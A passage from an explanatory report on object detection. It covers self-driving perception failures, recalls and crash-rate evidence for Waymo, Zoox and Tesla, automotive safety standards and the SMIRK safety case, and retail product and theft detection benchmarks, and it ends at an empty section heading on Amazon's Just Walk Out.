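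Radar measures distance without needing a clear image, so it might well have detected some of the vehicles that FSD lost. None of these documents compares crash rates for similar cars with and without radar in the same visibility, so the size of any benefit is unknown. More sensors would also not help with errors in later stages, as in the Uber crash, where the car had three kinds of sensor and detected Herzberg in time.

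### Smoke, floods and closed roads

Waymo and Zoox robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, but they have had trouble with unusual scenes, where the car has to interpret the objects together as well as detect each one.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid firefighters at work, at a scene nobody had yet closed off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. In July, Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox found no other event of this kind.

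Smoke is difficult for perception systems because it has no fixed shape for a detector to draw a box around and it hides whatever is behind it. Lidar does not solve this, because dense smoke scatters its light. The filing does not identify what eventually made the car brake. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then released new software on 15 July.

Waymo has issued several recalls in the past year:

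| Recall | Problem | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus was still showing its stop signals | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

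The first three counts come from Waymo's filings. The November count comes from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls, which is the number in the earlier filing on construction zones. All these figures include every car that had the affected software, whether or not it ever made the error. The counts therefore rise as the fleet grows and do not measure how serious a defect is.

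On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception worked in this case, and the error was in the car's response. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where fast roads were likely to flood.

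The construction-zone cases are harder to classify. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the Bay Area cases to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car that makes the first error may have detected the cones correctly but driven between them to avoid another hazard. Waymo's June update addressed both errors and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

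A self-driving car may detect each traffic cone easily, but inferring from a row of cones which side of the road is closed is harder, especially when the gaps are wide enough for a car. Measuring the share of cones detected would not reveal a failure to make this inference, so developers also need to test whether the car identifies the closed lane.

Despite the June update, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers reports from the new recall documents. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

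The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. At the end of November, this was still its only remedy for the closed-lane defect.

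The other November recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. An officer's gesture can override a green light, so the car has to detect the officer, interpret a movement that spans several frames, and give it priority over the signal. The cars failed to stay stopped, which suggests that they responded correctly at first, but this does not show whether they then misread the gesture or gave it too little weight. The Machine Record cites a report indicating that Waymo had already installed an update for this problem.

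### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's first recall involving school buses resulted from an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

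Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the defect was in the decision to move again, since the cars had been stopping for the bus. It was aware of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November and of no collisions. It installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced its changes. Waymo installed the software over 12 days, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old version.

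NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading children with its lights on and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The software had sent its uncertain case to a person, as many monitors are meant to do. The update to the rule about blocking buses would not have prevented this error.

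In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed its update. NHTSA is investigating what caused them and whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026 (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026).

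### What the cases have in common

In several of these cases, the car had detected the important object. Uber's car detected Herzberg, and Waymo's cars detected the flood and stopped for the school buses. The failures came from unstable labels, wrong predictions or bad priorities. Measuring the detection rate would not have exposed these failures, which is a reason to test perception together with the software that uses its output.

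Rules designed to keep traffic moving caused some of the worst behaviour. Cruise's car pulled over to clear the lane, and Waymo's cars moved off to avoid blocking a bus. Both responses are reasonable, but they become dangerous if the car misperceives the scene. A car that has stopped safely therefore needs stronger evidence to move again than it needed to stop.

Human backup also failed in different ways. Uber's safety driver wasn't watching, Tesla's drivers got warnings too late or not at all, and Waymo's remote worker gave the wrong answer.

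The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one error can appear in many of them almost at once. Five Waymo cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Such errors are not independent trials, but they are an urgent reason to stop the fleet. Shared software also lets a company restrict all its cars within hours, as Waymo did after the flood.

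### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports record a system's failures but not its successes. If drivers had used FSD for 10 million miles in poor visibility, nine crashes in those conditions would be one per 1.1 million miles. Over a billion miles, the rate would be one per 111 million. NHTSA's documents do not give the actual mileage. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

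Mileage can still support a rough inference. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. From these figures and its discussions with the company, NHTSA concluded that other similar incidents had probably already happened.

Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, so they covered about 14 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. Most of those miles involved no school bus, so this rate doesn't measure how often the cars pass a stopped bus when they meet one. A car that passes one in every 10 stopped buses would have the same rate per mile as a car that passes one in every 1,000 but meets a hundred times as many per mile. It would be more useful to divide the citations by the number of encounters with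 stopped buses, which Waymo could estimate from its recordings.

Citations also undercount failures. Waymo found its first known case through its own monitoring, and police issued no citation for it. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record drivers who pass it illegally. A district with such cameras will report more violations than one without them, even if the robotaxis behave the same in both.

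The finding that most school-bus incidents came after the update has a similar weakness. The defective software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and about 50 more weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. If there had been one incident a week before the update and one every five weeks after it, there would have been nine before and ten after, so most would have followed the update even though it cut the rate by 80%. The later incidents show that cars were still passing buses, but not how much the update helped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the change.

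In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that human drivers often break the rule on that road. But one incident is far too small a sample to compare how often they break it with how often Waymo does. Crash rates for whole fleets allow a better comparison, though a fleet can have a low crash rate and still handle a rare situation badly.

Crash reports can also leave the cause unclear. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that was hit from behind while stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged. A nearly identical fatal crash had happened in Florida weeks earlier. A false detection could have stopped the cars, which would suggest that unexpected braking is more dangerous than it appeared in the closed investigation. But driver-assistance systems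 can also stop a car when the driver does not respond to warnings. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) notes that Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the public record does not show why the cars stopped.

A system may be switched on during a crash and still not have contributed to it. A Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, but the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Similarly, one cannot tell from the collision alone whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January 2026 could have detected the child in time to stop. NHTSA opened an investigation into the collision.

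To separate these explanations, investigators need the sensor recordings, the objects the software detected in each frame, its predictions, and its braking and steering commands. To estimate how often the failure happens, they also need the number of similar encounters for each software version, including those that ended safely.

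## How self-driving perception is assured

A carmaker has to judge whether a perception system is safe before any crash data exist. It usually presents that judgement as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Four standards guide developers in building a safety case. Regulators differ in whether they examine the evidence before sale or after something has gone wrong.

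### What the four standards cover

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a software fault. The developer rates each hazard on its severity (0 to 3), how often the situation arises (exposure, 1 to 4) and how hard the harm is to avoid (controllability, 0 to 3). If no rating is zero, the sum of the three determines the safety level. A sum of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest. Hazards with a lower sum need only ordinary quality management.

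A detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken, a problem that ISO 21448 covers and ISO 26262 does not. Under ISO 21448, the developer looks for conditions that trigger errors, such as low sun, decides how much risk is acceptable, and tests the system in known dangerous situations. The developer also has to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet, and consider how drivers might misuse the system.

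A hazard can rate low under ISO 26262 and still need work under ISO 21448. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give an example from Qualcomm, a supplier of driver-assistance chips. A car allows hands-free driving only on motorways, but on a road beside a motorway, the software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers the feature. The engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, for a total of 6, so ISO 26262 requires only quality management. ISO 21448 requires a further risk assessment because severity and controllability are both above zero.

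ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components and works alongside the other two. The developer derives safety requirements for the network, links each one to requirements for the training and test data, and keeps monitoring the network after release. Any modified version needs new approval before use.

None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so developers have to choose and defend their own limits, which can conflict. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues require the motorway check to be right at least 99% of the time, with at most one false result in ten hours. At five checks a second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in the 180,000 checks made over ten hours. The second limit is far stricter unless the errors come in long runs, so an assessor should find out which limit the tests covered.

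UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, calls for independent assessment, and requires measurements during operation that would reveal false assumptions. It does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark, so a well-built safety case can still set a weak safety target.

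For a pedestrian whom a car misses at dusk, the work divides like this:

| Possible cause | Document | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault freezes the camera image | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault and put the car in a safe state |
| The camera works, but dark clothes blend into the background | ISO 21448 | Identify dusk as a trigger, test it and reduce the risk |
| The training images contain few pedestrians at dusk | ISO/PAS 8800 | Set and check a data requirement for dusk |
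| Each team assumes that another has dealt with dusk | UL 4600 | Show in one argument how the evidence fits together |

### Building a safety case: SMIRK

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, data and complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), so outsiders can check it, which is rare. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the assurance work into six stages and calls for 34 pieces of evidence.

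The simulated car's radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a convolutional detector, YOLOv5, searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a runtime monitor checks whether the part of the image containing the pedestrian resembles the training images. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, and it rebuilds unfamiliar objects badly. If the image passes this check and satisfies some simple physical rules, the car brakes at full force.

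The safety case starts with the claim that the car brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. This claim holds only within very narrow stated operating conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line.

The next step is to turn the claim into requirements. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and needless braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has no chance to intervene when the car brakes needlessly. They therefore allowed many more misses than false alarms. This reasoning would not apply to a car without a driver.

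The training and test data came from 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures. Three figures were used for training, two for internal tests and three for the final test, which a separate team ran. The final test had 208,884 images but showed only three people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The test is therefore strong evidence about how the detector handles distances and walking angles, but weak evidence about how it handles people who look different from these three.

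The final test gave these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false alarms. Adding the monitor cut them from 330 to 23, enough to solve the problem, but raised misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. The last row contradicts this, because the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results were judged against a limit of 3%.

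Of the 2,762 misses the monitor added, 2,546 (92%) were of the road worker. He was unlike anyone in the training images, so the monitor probably treated him as an unfamiliar object. All the extra misses were within 50 metres, where braking matters most. The effect could be worse in use than the 3.2% suggests, because SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once the monitor rejects it.

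Borg and colleagues also tested the whole SMIRK system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked every time, but two of the original 25 runs still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. In the remaining tests, SMIRK never braked for cones, cubes or other shapes. Even if all 50 pedestrian runs were independent, the rule of three would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in at most about 6% of such encounters.

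The last part of a safety case lists the remaining risks. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK's detector does worse on pedestrians at the edge of the picture and on children more than 80 metres away. With the monitor on, it missed 22% of the pedestrians at the edge. The monitor was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and the simulated background hardly varied, so the tests contained few things that a detector might mistake for a person. The safety case also leaves out deliberate attacks, as ISO 21448 does. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

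Dusk is outside SMIRK's operating conditions, so the safety case does not cover it. A real car would still have to detect dusk, and SMIRK's monitor cannot reliably do this. An early version of the monitor checked the whole image and could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not distinguish simple shapes from pedestrians. The final version checks only the area around a detected pedestrian, so it does not run if the detector misses someone at dusk.

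A developer could close this gap with a light sensor that switches the feature off at dusk and tells the driver. To keep the feature working at dusk, the developer would have to change every step of the safety case. They would have to widen the operating conditions, set a limit on missed pedestrians in low light, train on images taken at dusk, test on dusk images separately, and add a monitor that can detect poor visibility even when no pedestrian has been found.

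### Approval before sale and investigation afterwards

In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates if a defect appears later. At the start of 2026, the main rules were these:

| Rules | Before use | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
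| UN | National authorities approve vehicle types under shared regulations | Regulation 157 covered automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, and a vote on a broader regulation was due in June 2026 |
| EU | An authority audits the maker's safety management and tests the vehicle | A 2022 regulation allowed driverless vehicles, up to 1,500 of each type a year |
| UK | The government authorises each self-driving vehicle or type | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 was law, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 |
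| US | The maker certifies its own vehicles | No federal approval of automated driving, but companies had to report crashes, and some states required permits |

UK law requires a self-driving vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The EU's AI Act leaves perception in approved vehicles largely to vehicle law. In the US, a federal standard issued in 2024 covers only emergency braking, not automated driving as a whole. It requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, with an original deadline of September 2029.

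Approval beforehand protects the public from faults that the authority can find in documents and a limited number of tests. Such tests will usually miss rare failures, and each software update may invalidate the approval. The American approach lets companies release and improve systems faster, and NHTSA can draw on millions of miles of real driving. But NHTSA often acts only after someone has been hurt, and then has to obtain the evidence from the company.

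### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

In its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA (2026) sent Tesla 24 numbered requests on 2 July, more than two and a half years after the fatal crash under investigation. Much of the evidence it requested could have gone into a safety case before release.

NHTSA requires Tesla to report, for each type of sensor, the greatest distance at which it can detect an object, the greatest distance at which the system can classify one, and the accuracy of its speed measurements. Tesla has to give these figures for clear, well-lit conditions and for fog, smoke and glare, and state the severity of the conditions, such as the density of the fog. If Tesla has no such figures, it has to explain how it expects performance to change and why.

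NHTSA also requires Tesla to report how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, to alert the driver, and to hand over control. Tesla must measure each time from when the obstruction first appears. It also has to list the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

Whether a car can stop in time depends on both how far away an obstacle can be identified and how quickly the software or driver reacts. Suppose glare cuts the distance at which the cameras can identify a stopped car to 90 metres (an invented figure). At 65 mph, with the 0.4-second delay and braking used earlier, the software needs about 82 metres to stop, which leaves about 8 metres to spare. A driver reacts more slowly and needs the 114 metres calculated earlier, so if the software fails and the driver can see no farther than the cameras, the driver cannot stop in time. To make that possible,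 the car would have to slow to about 56 mph beforehand, and it travels another 29 metres at 65 mph for every second of delay in recognising the glare.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the runtime monitor that should detect poor visibility. The agency wants the number of correct warnings, false warnings and misses for two versions of the monitor, their thresholds, and how many training and test images showed fog, glare or dust. It also asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. NHTSA's engineers could use this data to check whether the monitor does poorly in fog despite a good average, or whether the test contained too little fog to tell.

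In another request, NHTSA asks about the trade-off between needless braking and misses. Tesla has to report any change in the number of misses for every update since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility. A monitor that recognises fog in time does little good if the driver doesn't notice the alert. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

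To calculate crash rates, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage since July 2024, divided between FSD, the simpler assistance modes and manual driving. These figures would not give a crash rate for fog, which requires the mileage driven in fog. NHTSA also asks about what drivers believe the system can do. It lists 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

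Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond fully or risk a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Once a fleet has driven far enough, its crash rate offers a check on the safety case. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for a detailed comparison with human drivers. The latest results, in Waymo's *Safety Impact*, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas, up to June 2026:

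| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

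The first three pairs of counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple Poisson calculation, which allows for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treats the human rate as exact.

Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

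*Rise of the machines* (2026), the most recent independent study, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or test vehicles from all companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. About 22% met that standard or possibly did. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

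Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). They also hit the vehicle in front 91% less often. The study included only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, too few for a conclusion. The cyclist crash rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's newer figures fill this gap, but no independent group has yet confirmed them with the same method.

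Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging which crashes people would report is subjective, and they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. As a check, they found police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had not. Their analysis was independent of Waymo, but the company supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

Critics also question whether the comparison is fair, because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This supports the overall result, though empty cars probably still account for part of the reduction in injuries.

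A second objection is that the human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that these drivers are part of the traffic its cars replace. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models. Recent models have better safety equipment, but their drivers can still be drunk or distracted. Neither comparison shows how Waymo's cars compare with a consistently careful driver, which is the standard in the UK law.

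Quartz (2026) reports a further criticism, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The results cover only those roads. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, likewise calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in autumn 2026.

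Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet with that same underlying rate would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. Waymo therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries for now.

For other companies, researchers can compare only the share of crashes of each kind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to NHTSA, without needing mileage data. But if 25% of a company's crashes happen at junctions, compared with 40% for human drivers, the company might have fewer crashes at junctions or more crashes elsewhere. The method can show where a fleet's problems lie, but not whether the fleet is safer than human drivers.

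### What crash rates reveal about perception

Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that its perception errors seldom lead to injury on the streets where it drives. If its cars often failed to detect pedestrians in their path, a 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes would be very hard to explain. The seven crashes amount to 2.6 per 100 million miles. This rate doesn't measure perception failures, because a pedestrian may have walked into the side of a car, or the software may have detected the person but predicted the wrong path. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

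Crash data don't include missed detections that end harmlessly, so a fleet could have a low crash rate largely because of luck or backup systems. To find out, the developer has to search the fleet's recordings for people the detector missed.

False alarms are slightly easier to trace, because a car that brakes for nothing risks being hit from behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. A large increase in such crashes is therefore unlikely, but the result doesn't measure how often the cars brake for objects that aren't there.

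The results also come from one combination of sensors, software, maps and remote support, so they are weak evidence about a camera-only system or the same detector in a different car. Even for Waymo, they average over many software versions, although more than 80% of the miles date from 2025 and 2026. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether to release a new version, and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

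Crash rates cannot yet show how often self-driving cars miss pedestrians at dusk. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo's cars may drive more at night, but neither group's mileage is available by time of day. The study also counts dawn and dusk as daylight. Evidence about dusk therefore has to come from tests designed for it, with enough different pedestrians to support the developer's claimed miss rate.

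## Object detection in shops: errors, harms and checks

American law requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but shops generally have no duty to report a wrong bill or a false accusation. Evidence about shops' errors therefore comes mostly from laboratory tests, news reports and a few official investigations.

Shops use cameras for four main tasks. At a checkout, a network names and counts the products on the counter. In a shop without tills, cameras and other sensors track what each customer takes from the shelves and puts back. Shelf-reading software looks for gaps and misplaced products. Theft software looks for items that a customer did not scan, or for movements that resemble hiding something. Some shops also compare customers' faces with a watchlist, a related task that involves identifying people rather than objects.

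### Finding items on a crowded shelf

A photograph of a supermarket shelf contains far more objects than most detectors were designed for. *Precise Detection in Densely Packed Scenes* (Goldman, Herzig and colleagues, 2019) introduced the SKU-110K benchmark, which contains 11,762 such photographs from thousands of supermarkets. They show an average of 147 items each, compared with about eight objects in a COCO image. The benchmark requires detectors to locate the items but not to identify them.

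Identical packages side by side can cause errors in non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. Suppose a detector draws a correct box around each of two packages and a third box covering half of each. The third box has an IoU of 0.33 with either correct box, so a suppression threshold of 0.5 does not remove it, and the software counts three packages.

Goldman and colleagues trained their detector to predict how well each box fits its object, then grouped overlapping boxes into clusters and kept one box per cluster. This raised average precision from 0.41 to 0.49, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. RetinaNet scored 0.46 and Faster R-CNN 0.05. The best system still miscounted by an average of 14.5 items per photograph, or about 10%. Several of the researchers worked for Trax, which sells shelf-reading software.

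A year later, Rong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *A Solution to Product detection in Densely Packed Scenes*, reached an average precision of 0.587 with a tuned version of Cascade R-CNN, which builds on Faster R-CNN. Average precision falls when boxes fit loosely as well as when the detector misses items, so this score doesn't mean that it missed 41% of them. A shop that only wants to find empty shelves can tolerate loose boxes.

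### Getting the whole basket right

A checkout system must identify every product correctly, because a single mistake makes the bill wrong. *RPC* (Wei, Cui and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark for this task with 200 products and 30,000 photographs of a checkout counter, each showing about 12 items. The networks had to learn from pictures of single products on a turntable instead of labelled checkout photographs, because a shop can't photograph every combination of its products and its range keeps changing.

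Wei and colleagues tried four kinds of training image:

| Training images | Baskets entirely right | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single products | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Cut-out products pasted together | 9.3% | 80.7% |
| Pasted images restyled to look like checkout photographs | 45.6% | 95.5% |
| Both kinds of pasted image | 56.7% | 96.6% |

The best detector had an mAP of nearly 97% but got more than two in five baskets wrong. If errors are independent, a detector that handles 95.4% of items correctly gets 0.954^12, or about 57%, of 12-item baskets entirely right. To get 99% of those baskets right, it could make only one error in about 1,200 items. The share of baskets the best detector got right fell from 73% for baskets of 3 to 10 items to 42% for baskets of 15 to 20. It missed items, reported items that weren't there, confused similar packages and made mistakes where products lay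 close together.

Newer networks would probably do better, but later results on these photographs are not always comparable. *Enhanced Self-Checkout System for Retail Based on Improved YOLOv10* (2024) describes a detector trained on 80% of the checkout photographs and tested on another 10%, so it did not have to learn from single products, the hardest part of the original task. Competition scores also vary widely. In the checkout-video task of the 2022 AI City Challenge, the winning team scored a perfect 1.00 and the runner-up 0.48, according to the ranking in *A Region-Based Deep Learning Approach to Automated Retail Checkout* (2022).

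### Telling similar products apart

Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin (2026), in *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap*, put the number of products in a hypermarket in the millions, with new ones added every day and frequent changes of packaging. Two products may differ only in size, flavour or a line of small print, and blur or glare from a freezer door can hide the difference. A network with a fixed list of classes would need retraining for every new product.

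Zhang and colleagues, who work for Walmart, avoid this by matching pictures instead. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software picks the product whose catalogue picture has the closest list. To add a product, the shop only has to add its picture. In training, the network receives a shelf photograph q, a catalogue picture p of the same product and a picture n of a similar but different one. The loss is

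max(0, d(q, p)² − d(q, n)² + α)

where d is the distance between two lists and α is a margin. With a margin of 0.2 and squared distances of 0.5 to the right product and 0.6 to the wrong one, the loss is 0.1. The right product is already closer, but training continues to separate the two until the gap reaches the margin.

The network was tested on 5,043 product images cut from photographs of real shelves, with 2,155 products to choose from. Its first choice was right 80.7% of the time, and the right product was among its first five choices 94.7% of the time. These figures give all 43 product categories equal weight. Counting every image equally, the first choice was right about 78% of the time. Removing every tested product from the training data lowered the 80.7% figure only to 80.2%, which is good evidence that the method can handle new products.

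Accuracy varied widely between categories. The network was right for 98% of frozen meals but only 61% of painkillers and 52% of motor oils, whose packages often look alike. It beat a general-purpose Google model by 12 points overall but did worse on frozen pizza (79% against 95%). A shop should therefore ask for results on the products it sells. The network is a transformer, but convolutional detectors such as YOLO often find each item first, a step that Zhang and colleagues consider largely solved.

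This is a company's test of its own system on private images, so outsiders can't repeat it, although Walmart has released the network. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) points out that each curated public benchmark for retail covers only a small part of a real shop's range. Collecting pictures from the web is cheaper but gives networks shortcuts to learn. A search for "brie cheese", for example, returns many pictures of supermarket packaging, so a network may learn the brand instead of the product. Identical copies of a picture under different file names can also end up in both the training and test sets.

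### Detecting theft

At self-checkouts, theft software usually compares the items a camera detects with the items the customer scans. On the shop floor, it may look for unusual movements instead. Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, tested this approach in an American shop with six cameras. Convolutional networks found each shopper and located 17 points on the body. Another model, trained on almost 20 million frames of normal shopping, then scored how unusual the movements were. Discarding the images and keeping only body positions protects privacy, but the model then can't tell a stolen item from the shopper's own phone.

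The best of three such models had an AUROC of 0.87 on 898 thefts that researchers acted out and 0.63 on 53 real ones from the same shop. If the scores for theft and for normal shopping follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half the theft frames would also flag about 5% of normal frames in the staged test and about 32% in the real one. In daily use, nearly all alerts would be false, because theft frames made up 44% of the real test set but would be a tiny share of a day's video.

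The 53 incidents came from two years of the security team's records, which leave out thefts that nobody noticed. Earlier research had even weaker evidence. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (2025) describes a dataset in which people pretended to steal in four prescribed ways. One camera filmed them, and the setting was not a real shop. A supplier's test on acted thefts is therefore a poor guide to how well a system detects real ones.

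Yao and colleagues also retrained the models once or twice a day on new video that the system had judged normal. The updated models beat the fixed ones in 91.6% of comparisons. A theft the system misses can enter the training data as normal shopping, so the researchers added staged thefts to each update to limit this. They also kept the alert threshold fixed. Resetting it after each update improved the scores by 1% to 2% but made the false alarm rate vary widely.

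### Amazon's Just Walk Out

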